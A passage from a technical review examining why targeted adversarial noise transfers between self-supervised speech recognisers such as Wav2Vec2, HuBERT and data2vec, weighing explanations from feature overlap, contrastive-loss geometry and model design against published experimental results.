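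In the second experiment, Olivier and colleagues tested an easier speech attack, which aimed only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript, with noise at 30 dB. They trained five small Conformers, which are Transformers with added convolutions, on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, changing only the random seed. The attack succeeded for 96% to 100% of the recordings on the proxy. On the other four models, the rate ranged from 11% to 28% and averaged 18%.

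They contrast this with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues found for whole sentences on DeepSpeech2, but the two experiments differed in architecture and attack as well as target. They did not try whole sentences on the Conformers. Abdullah and colleagues' data provide a better control, because attacks on the same DeepSpeech2 copies never transferred when the target was an unrelated sentence, but sometimes did when it was the attacked copy's second-choice transcript.

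Together, these results make it likely that precise targets transfer less well. They also show that supervised recognisers share some weaknesses, enough for an attack to add one word in almost a fifth of cases. Much of the difference between a word and a sentence may arise because every word in the sentence has to transfer. If each word of a five-word target transferred independently 18% of the time, the whole sentence would transfer about once in 5,000 attempts (0.18^5). At 80% per word, it would transfer a third of the time. Words in a sentence are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate difference in overlap could separate attacks that seem never to transfer from attacks that often do.

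### Whether self-supervised models learn nearly everything

The claim that predicting hidden audio requires nearly all the features is the weakest part of the argument. A network has to learn only the features that help with its prediction task, and these differ from task to task.

Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained small networks to pick out a future moment of speech from a set of distractors. When the distractors came from several speakers, networks that did better at this task also identified speakers better (the correlation between pretraining loss and speaker error rate was 0.76). The correlation was −0.07 when the distractors came from the same recording, as in Wav2Vec2, where the speaker's identity did not help to tell them apart.

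HuBERT loses speaker information in another way, through repeated rounds of labelling and training. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) ran three rounds with Base-sized models. With each round, the final layers carried more information about words and less about the speaker. Replacing HuBERT's loss with Wav2Vec2's contrastive loss made no comparable difference. A Wav2Vec2 model they trained for comparison resembled the first-round HuBERT, whose last layers still held plenty of speaker information. These models therefore discard different information.

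That does not refute the conclusion, because two models' features can also overlap when both models discard the same information. If the pretraining tasks all favour speech sounds over details of the speaker and the room, the models may learn similar features without capturing most of the information in the audio.

The idea of exhaustive learning also leads to a false prediction. If a self-supervised model had nearly all the features, it would have those that a supervised model uses, and noise made on the supervised model should fool it. But noise from Olivier and colleagues' unpretrained networks had almost none of the intended effect on pretrained ones, and ordinary waveform noise made on Whisper often left Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT close to their clean error rates. One possible defence is that fine-tuning teaches the recogniser to ignore many of the features its encoder has learned. Transfer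 would then depend on the overlap between the features that the finished recognisers use, which an exhaustive encoder does not guarantee.

Image research gives a further reason to doubt this explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted the fragile patterns that a supervised classifier used on CIFAR-10 and trained new networks on pictures in which only those patterns were informative. They trained these networks with supervised learning and three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning, predicting hidden patches and removing noise. The worst of the four methods reached only 31% of the accuracy it achieved with normal pictures, compared with 79% when the pictures contained robust patterns. Self-supervised learning evidently does not pick up every fragile pattern that a supervised network uses.

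### Similarity on clean speech

Several studies have measured how similarly two speech models represent the same recordings. One common method is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for a weighted sum of the first model's values and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the two models' vectors for the same time steps, one per row, with each column shifted to a mean of zero, the linear version is

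CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no value in one is correlated with any value in the other.

The evidence for the overlap argument is mixed. Chung and colleagues compared nine small self-supervised models and found that models trained with the same objective were always more alike than models trained with different objectives, even when their architectures differed. If every objective led to nearly the same full set of features, the choice of objective should matter less than it did here.

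*Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury, 2024) compared Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, in both Base and Large sizes, on about four hours of clean speech. Individual values in one model seldom closely matched any in the other, but weighted sums of the other model's values reproduced them well. The models had therefore learned similar information but arranged it differently. Their lower layers were alike, but their final layers were very different. Fine-tuning on transcripts changed the upper layers most, so similarity between two pretrained encoders may not carry over to the recognisers that attackers target.

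None of these comparisons includes a supervised recogniser, so they cannot show that self-supervised models are more alike than supervised ones. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) comes closest by comparing WavLM with a supervised network, but that network identifies speakers rather than transcribing speech. Ollerenshaw and colleagues, cited in the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), compared the layers of supervised convolutional, LSTM and Transformer recognisers and found a regular pattern of similarity only in the convolutional ones.

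Even a complete set of such measurements would not settle the matter, because the argument requires models to rely on the same features, and models can be similar on clean speech without doing so. The redundancy of speech, which is central to the argument, makes this possible. Suppose a low-frequency cue a and a high-frequency cue b always have the same value in natural speech, and one model reads only a while the other reads only b. Their outputs on clean recordings are identical, so both CCA and CKA give a perfect score of 1, but noise that changes only a will fool the first model and leave the second unaffected.

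Low CKA similarity is also inconclusive, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a representation varies most on natural speech, while adversarial noise may act along directions that hardly vary.

### Measuring overlap with an attack

A more suitable test measures how two models respond to the same adversarial noise. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports an early version of this test for images. It estimates that the perturbations that fool a network span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different networks share a significant fraction of this space.

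Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested representations directly. They perturbed one picture until a proxy network represented it almost like a second, unrelated picture, then gave both pictures to a victim network and measured the cosine similarity between its two representations. If the victim relies on the same features as the proxy, it should also represent the pictures similarly. They repeated this for 9,900 pairs, and separately measured how often an ordinary targeted attack made the victim choose one particular class out of 1,000.

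The proxy was a ResNet-50, in an ordinary version and in a "slightly robust" one trained to withstand very small perturbations.

| Victim network | Similarity, ordinary proxy | Similarity, slightly robust proxy | Targeted success, ordinary proxy | Targeted success, slightly robust proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 77.9% | 84.0% |
| NASNet Large | 0.36 | 0.54 | 60.3% | 81.6% |
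| Xception | 0.46 | 0.59 | 45.9% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 15.3% | 64.5% |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 33.4% |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.4% | 11.2% |

For every victim, the proxy with more overlap also gave the more successful attack, as expected from the argument. Comparisons between victims are less clear. The attack fooled NASNet 60% of the time at a similarity of 0.36, but almost never fooled CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, at 0.53. Each network has its own typical similarity between unrelated pictures, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

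Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through a small number of especially vulnerable features. This fits the view that a sentence is a more demanding target than a single class. The same test would work on speech. An experimenter could alter one recording so that Wav2Vec2 represents it like another, then compare how the altered recording affects HuBERT and an equally accurate supervised recogniser.

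### Shared recordings, shared design and stronger proxies

Most of the self-supervised models that Olivier and colleagues attacked were trained on the same audiobooks, which alone might explain the transfer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show how data can produce shared weaknesses. They trained tiny networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the classes had to share dimensions and interfered with one another. When the parts of the input varied independently, attacks transferred between networks with different random seeds only 5% of the time. The rate was 33% when inputs for pairs of classes occurred together, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes, because the stronger correlations made the networks arrange the classes internally in nearly the same way.

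In speech, however, training on the same recordings is not enough for attacks to transfer. Olivier and colleagues' networks without pretraining learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks and largely resisted the attacks. Shared audio probably helps, but it is not necessary, because noise made on an audiobook-trained Wav2Vec2 also had some effect on the Common Voice version. How much it helps may also depend on the training task. Stevinson and colleagues' explanation would fit the speech results if learning to predict audio made a network follow the correlations in the sound more closely than learning to transcribe does.

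The comparison with unpretrained networks also shows that the shared Wav2Vec2 design is not enough on its own to cause the transfer. It does not show whether the design is necessary, because every self-supervised victim had it. In image models, the training method mattered more than the design. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50, and poorly between different self-supervised methods. Attacks may transfer better between Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and data2vec because all three predict masked speech from its context, which makes their tasks more alike than those in the image study. If so, similar training matters more than self-supervision itself.

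The quality of the proxy explains more than the original argument implies. Olivier and colleagues generated adversarial noise on four recognisers, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained Wav2Vec2 Base encoder but with different amounts of transcribed speech. The table shows the character-level targeted score for each recogniser's noise, averaged over seven self-supervised victim models that were pretrained separately.

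| Transcribed speech used for the proxy | Proxy's clean WER | Average targeted score on the victims |
|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 3.4% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 6.2% | 12% |
| 10 hours | 11.1% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 24.5% | 6% |

All four proxies had the same pretraining, so they started with the same features, but only the one with the most fine-tuning worked well. The victim's fine-tuning mattered much less. Noise from HuBERT Large scored 56% on the victim fine-tuned on 960 hours and 45% on the one fine-tuned on one hour. Pretraining therefore seems to be enough to make a victim vulnerable, while a good proxy also needs thorough training on transcripts. This may be because a poorly trained recogniser makes peculiar errors, so noise can fool it without exploiting weaknesses that other models share.

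Self-supervised proxies might also work well because they are slightly robust, like the ResNet-50 that was Springer and colleagues' best proxy. The white-box tests give this some support. But that ResNet-50 improved attacks on every kind of network Springer and colleagues tested, whereas targeted noise made with Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT put almost none of the attacker's words into supervised models' transcripts.

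The pretrained and unpretrained Base networks responded differently to the same noise, so a better proxy cannot explain the difference. Greater feature overlap would produce this difference, but so would any other effect of pretraining that makes two networks respond alike to small changes in the sound.

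## Explanations from the geometry of representations and from model design

The contrastive loss used to pretrain Wav2Vec2 may place the representations of different speech sounds so close together that faint noise can turn one into another. Image experiments support this explanation, but it fits the speech results poorly. The network's design may also matter, since Wav2Vec2 takes in the raw waveform and has no recurrent layers, and both seem to help attacks transfer. But the design is not enough without pretraining.

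### How a contrastive loss can narrow the margins

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, compared contrastive pretraining with supervised training on pictures and video. In contrastive pretraining, the software takes a picture x, makes an altered version x⁺ (for example with different colours) and uses the other pictures in the batch as negatives, x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on. The loss is

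L(x) = −log [ s(x, x⁺) / (s(x, x⁺) + Σ_i s(x, x_i⁻)) ], where s(a, b) = exp(f(a)ᵀf(b)/τ)

Here f(x) is the network's representation, scaled to a length of one so that it lies on the surface of a sphere, and τ is a temperature. Wav2Vec2's loss has the same form. Minimising it pulls the two versions of a picture together and pushes the picture away from all the negatives. Without labels, the software cannot tell which negatives show the same kind of object, so the loss also pushes one dog away from another. Gupta and colleagues call such pairs false negatives, and argue that they make a network fragile:

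- Every picture repels every other one, so the pictures spread almost evenly over the sphere.
- Each class then covers a wide region that reaches right up to its neighbours. Supervised training can instead gather a class into a tight cluster, because nothing pushes its members apart.
- Many pictures therefore lie close to a boundary between classes, and a small change can push them across it.

For the spreading, they cite a 2020 proof by Wang and Isola that, as the number of negatives grows, the loss comes to reward only keeping the versions of each picture together and distributing the pictures evenly.

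Their argument about wide classes is only a sketch. If N pictures in C classes share a sphere of area A, each class gets A/C and each picture A/N. They treat the ratio of these areas, N/C, as the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them, although area is not proportional to distance. In supervised training, distances within a class can shrink towards zero, so the ratio of distances has no upper limit. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, which would give a ratio of 5,000, but they measured 1.19. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, a region with 5,000 times the area is only about 7% wider, so even spreading should produce a ratio close to 1.

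### The evidence from pictures and video

The measured distances fit the argument better than the calculation does. After contrastive pretraining, CIFAR-10 images from different classes were on average 1.19 times as far apart as images from the same class. The ratio was 1.98 for supervised contrastive training, which uses a similar loss but treats all images of a class as matches.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks themselves, altering the images in nearly the same way for each method, and averaged the results over five runs. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they used publicly available networks. SimCLR is a standard contrastive method, and AutoAttack is a combination of four attacks.

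| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of accuracy lost to PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised, ordinary | 95.4% | 15.7% | 84% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 18.4% | 81% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 92.7% | 8.3% | 91% | 13.7% |
| ImageNet | Supervised | 76.7% | 28.2% | 63% | 16.2% |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 69.0% | 10.9% | 84% | 4.4% |
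| ImageNet | SwAV | 75.3% | 11.7% | 84% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet | BYOL | 74.6% | 32.6% | 56% | 17.3% |

SimCLR lost more of its accuracy than supervised training did on both datasets. Contrastive pretraining also did worse on video. On a dataset of human action clips, PGD cut a supervised network's accuracy from 59.4% to 15.6% and a contrastive network's from 75.5% to 6.3%.

BYOL, which uses no negatives, trains one copy of a network to match the output of another, as data2vec does. It was slightly more robust than the supervised network under every attack in the ImageNet test. A Transformer trained with DINO, another method without negatives, matched supervised training under the smallest PGD attack, but at four times the noise its accuracy was 14%, compared with 28% for the supervised network and 2% for a contrastive one.

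SwAV has no contrastive loss either, but it forces images to spread evenly over a set of clusters, and it lost as much accuracy to PGD as SimCLR did. The harm may therefore come from the even spreading, which can be produced with or without negative examples.

To test the cause, Gupta and colleagues changed SimCLR to drop any negative that was too similar to the original image. They started with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.99 and lowered it to 0.7 as the representations improved. Under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 13.4% to 24.9%, compared with 31.8% for supervised contrastive training. Measured by the share of accuracy lost, the change closed 68% of the gap. Two earlier methods of removing false negatives improved clean accuracy more but closed no more than a third of the gap, so higher clean accuracy alone does not explain the gain in robustness.

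The gap between SimCLR and ordinary supervised training was larger on ImageNet than with ten classes, which fits the argument less well. With ten equally common classes, one negative in ten is false, compared with only one in 1,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The comparison is rough because the noise levels and networks differed, but the larger gap may mean that a lack of attraction between pictures of the same class matters as much as repulsion between them.

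### False negatives in Wav2Vec2's pretraining

Wav2Vec2 draws its 100 distractors from other masked time steps in the same recording. Some of these must be false negatives, which contain the same speech sound as the step being predicted. English has about 40 speech sounds, so two or three distractors would match by chance if all sounds were equally common, and in practice some are much more common than others. A vowel that lasts a tenth of a second also covers five time steps, which can serve as distractors for one another. False negatives probably make up at least a few per cent of distractors, which is between the shares for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. SimCLR was also more fragile on CIFAR-100.

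*SCaLa* (2021) describes a training method that avoids the problem by choosing distractors only from steps with a different phoneme label. Wav2Vec2 cannot do this because its pretraining uses no labels.

Wav2Vec2's software removes some false negatives, a step that is not in the published formula. It compares each distractor's code with the true code and, if they are identical, sets the distractor's score to minus infinity, so that the distractor adds nothing to the sum in the loss. Lightrun's *Trivial/degenerate solution to Wav2vec 2*, a copy of a programmer's question, quotes the original code for this step. A later variant, in Hugging Face's *flash conformer*, does the same.

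This exclusion means the loss could fall to zero without the network learning anything. If the quantiser gave every moment the same code, the software would exclude every distractor. One user who trained Wav2Vec2 on recordings averaging seven minutes reported a similar collapse, in which the output vector was the same at every time step. The diversity term in the loss makes such a collapse less likely.

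The exclusion applies only if two time steps have the same entry in both codebooks. With 102,400 possible codes for about 40 speech sounds, two examples of the same vowel can easily have different codes and still be used as negatives for each other. Wav2Vec2 therefore has false negatives of the kind that Gupta and colleagues describe, but fewer than it would without the exclusion.

Unlike SimCLR's loss, Wav2Vec2's compares context vectors with codes shared by all recordings, rather than with one another. Wherever a code occurs, the loss pulls the context vector towards the same point, so the codes act a little like class labels. SimCLR's loss does not pull images of two different dogs together. Wav2Vec2's diversity term resembles SwAV's requirement that clusters be evenly sized and might do similar harm, but it acts on the codes, which the finished recogniser does not use.

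Choosing distractors from the same recording also has benefits, although neither of the papers cited here for them measures resistance to attack. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) notes that it can make representations ignore who is speaking, but that it is unclear how closely the distractors relate to the masked sound, because speech is hard to divide into units. *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) reports that a related contrastive network located the boundaries between speech sounds more accurately with distractors from the same recording. It scored 80.2 on conversational speech, where 100 is perfect, compared with 72.0 for distractors from mixed recordings. On read sentences the difference was under half a point.

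### Testing the geometric explanation on speech

If the contrastive loss made speech models vulnerable to transferred noise, models pretrained without it should resist that noise better. Data2vec is a better test of this than HuBERT because its loss uses no negative examples. HuBERT's loss still contrasts each label with all the others, and its 500 labels divide each speech sound among several groups. The table gives character-level targeted scores from Olivier and colleagues' single-proxy tests on Wav2Vec2 and data2vec victims of the same size. All four victims were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks.

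| Proxy (60,000 hours of audio) | Wav2Vec2 Base | data2vec Base | Wav2Vec2 Large | data2vec Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 44.7% | 47.2% | 37.3% | 47.8% |
| HuBERT Large | 55.6% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 69.0% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 47.5% | 46.7% | 42.2% | 51.0% |

Data2vec was as vulnerable as Wav2Vec2 in the Base size and more vulnerable in the Large size, even to noise generated on a proxy model with contrastive pretraining. Attacks can evidently transfer to models that were not pretrained contrastively.

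The geometric argument is about white-box attacks. Narrow margins would make a network easy to fool with noise made for it, but they would not alone explain why noise made for one network pushes another in the same direction. White-box tests on speech do not show the predicted weakness, since Wav2Vec2 usually resisted attacks as well as supervised models or better. However, the models compared differ in so many other ways that the tests could have missed a small harm from the contrastive loss.

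Fine-tuning may explain why the weakness does not appear. Baevski and colleagues fine-tune the Transformer to give high scores to the same character wherever it occurs. This can bring representations of the same sound closer together after pretraining has spread them apart. Measuring the distances between representations of the same sound and of different sounds, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether this happens.

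#### Swapping the loss

Huo and Dunbar came close to a direct test when they trained HuBERT with a contrastive loss and kept the labels, data and number of updates the same. The correlation between the network's vectors and the words spoken peaked at about 0.60 under both losses after one round of labelling and training, and at about 0.66 after a second. These correlations measure whether a representation contains the information, but not how wide the margins are, and two speech sounds can be perfectly distinguishable while lying very close together. Huo and Dunbar have published their trained networks, so someone could fine-tune both versions on the same transcripts and attack them. If Gupta and colleagues' argument holds for speech, the contrastive version should fail under fainter noise.

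#### Movement and margin

Even narrow margins do no harm if the noise hardly moves the representation. For a frozen encoder with a linear classifier, Mousavi and colleagues state this as a condition. The answer cannot change as long as

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ < m(x), where m(x) = min over j ≠ y of [(w_y − w_j)ᵀz(x) + b_y − b_j] / ‖w_y − w_j‖

Here z(x) is the representation, y is the correct answer, j is any wrong answer, and w and b are the classifier's weights and offsets. The left side is how far the noise moves the representation, and m(x) is the distance to the nearest boundary. If the noise moves a representation by 0.5 and the nearest boundary is 0.8 away, the answer does not change. If the boundary is 0.4 away, the answer may change, depending on the direction of movement. Gupta and colleagues' argument concerns only the right side.

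In the experiments by Mousavi and colleagues, movement seemed to matter much more than margin width. Stabilising the encoders' layers raised accuracy under attack by 46 percentage points, and then retraining the classifier to widen its margins added only 4 more. The comparison is imperfect, because the stabilised encoders also had wider margins, and retraining a classifier moves the boundaries without changing how the encoder arranges the sounds.

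Without a defence, all three encoders averaged 2% to 3% accuracy under attack, which is too low to show whether the contrastive one is weaker.

### Six design factors

Targeted attacks failed to transfer in early tests on DeepSpeech, so researchers looked for causes in the design of recognisers. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, could not find the causes on DeepSpeech itself because the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine with about 250,000 parameters. It computed fixed frequency features called MFCCs, processed them with convolutional and recurrent layers, and output characters.

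The researchers trained five copies of a model with identical settings, attacked each one to make it output a different digit, and tested the noise from each attack on the other four. They then repeated the experiment, changing one part of the model's design at a time.

| Change to the recogniser or its data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Input type: pictures of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
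| MFCCs: trainable layers instead of fixed features | 60% |
| Recurrence: a convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| Output type: one answer for the whole recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| Vocabulary: 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequence length: four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

The effect of sequence length is roughly what one would expect if each digit transferred independently. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, a four-digit sequence would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42^4).

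The attack penalised loud noise but set no firm limit on it, so the noise may have been louder in some versions than in others. Abdullah and colleagues also give no error bars. Differences as large as the one between 42% and 88% are probably real, but the increase from 42% to 60% is less certain.

The results also do not extend easily to large systems. When Abdullah and colleagues trained full-sized recognisers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, no attack transferred between them. Output type may also matter less in large systems. A speaker recognition model gives a single answer per recording, but *AS2T* (2022) reports that the best targeted attack succeeded only 17.8% of the time when transferred between such models, compared with 58.6% for an untargeted attack.

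Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably remain safe from targeted transfer attacks of this kind, because most of the features that block them also improve accuracy. Later the same year, Abdullah co-authored the paper in which such attacks did transfer between self-supervised models.

### Why Wav2Vec2's design might help an attacker

Olivier and colleagues point out that Wav2Vec2 lacks some of these obstacles. It has no MFCCs or recurrent layers, and it outputs characters, so there are few possible outputs at each step. They say this makes transfer more likely than with DeepSpeech2, but that one would still expect almost none given the six factors.

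#### Raw waveforms

Among the six factors, "input type" refers to the difference between speech and pictures, so the MFCC result is the relevant one for raw waveforms. MFCCs summarise each short frame of sound in a few numbers and discard much of the fine detail. Abdullah and colleagues think this gives the network smoother decision boundaries, which are harder to cross with noise made on another copy of the network. When trainable layers replace the MFCCs, an attacker can use details that the fixed features would have removed.

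Some of those details are specific to one network. The transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500 without MFCCs, but stayed constant with them. Abdullah and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the noise overfitted to the proxy. Precautions against overfitting, such as the dropout in Olivier and colleagues' attack, may therefore be especially useful on raw-waveform models.

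For an attack to transfer, it may matter more that two models take the same kind of input than that the input is raw audio. *AS2T* reports that the best proxy for one speaker recognition model was another that used the same type of frequency features, and concludes that transfer also depends on the training data. All the self-supervised models in Olivier and colleagues' main test process raw waveforms through nearly identical convolutional layers, whereas SpeechBrain's Transformer uses frequency features. Attacks can still transfer between models with different inputs. In the 2025 tests by Jin and colleagues, matching the early layers of WavLM, which takes raw waveforms, made noise more effective against Whisper, which takes spectrograms. That noise was loud, so the result may not hold at 30 dB.

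#### Recurrence and character outputs

A recurrent layer works step by step, so small differences between two networks can build up over a recording. This could explain why noise tuned to one copy fails on another, though Abdullah and colleagues did not test this mechanism. They replaced the recurrent layer with a convolution, which covers only a short stretch of sound. Wav2Vec2's Transformer connects every moment to every other, so it may not help the attacker as the convolution did.

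Comparisons between larger models do not show a strong effect of recurrence. In Olivier and colleagues' main test, SpeechBrain's Transformer and its partly recurrent model had almost the same targeted score (6.5% and 5.9%). Olivier and Raj found that untargeted noise made on an LSTM raised a Transformer's WER from 4% to 34%, so recurrence in the proxy did not prevent transfer.

Character outputs could help an attacker because the second model has fewer possible wrong answers. At each step, Wav2Vec2 has about 30 options, compared with about 5,000 word pieces for SpeechBrain's Transformer. But this cannot explain the contrast with DeepSpeech2, which also outputs characters. Abdullah and colleagues varied the number of words in the recogniser's vocabulary, but not the number of output symbols.

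#### The same design without pretraining

Wav2Vec2 networks without pretraining largely resisted noise made on pretrained ones, so the design alone is not enough for attacks to transfer, though it might still be necessary. Recurrent layers or fixed frequency features could prevent transfer even between two models that rely on the same patterns, and pretraining would then matter only in networks without such obstacles. An experiment could test this by pretraining one network on raw waveforms and another on spectrograms, with the same masked-prediction task and recordings, and comparing how often attacks from a third model transfer to each.
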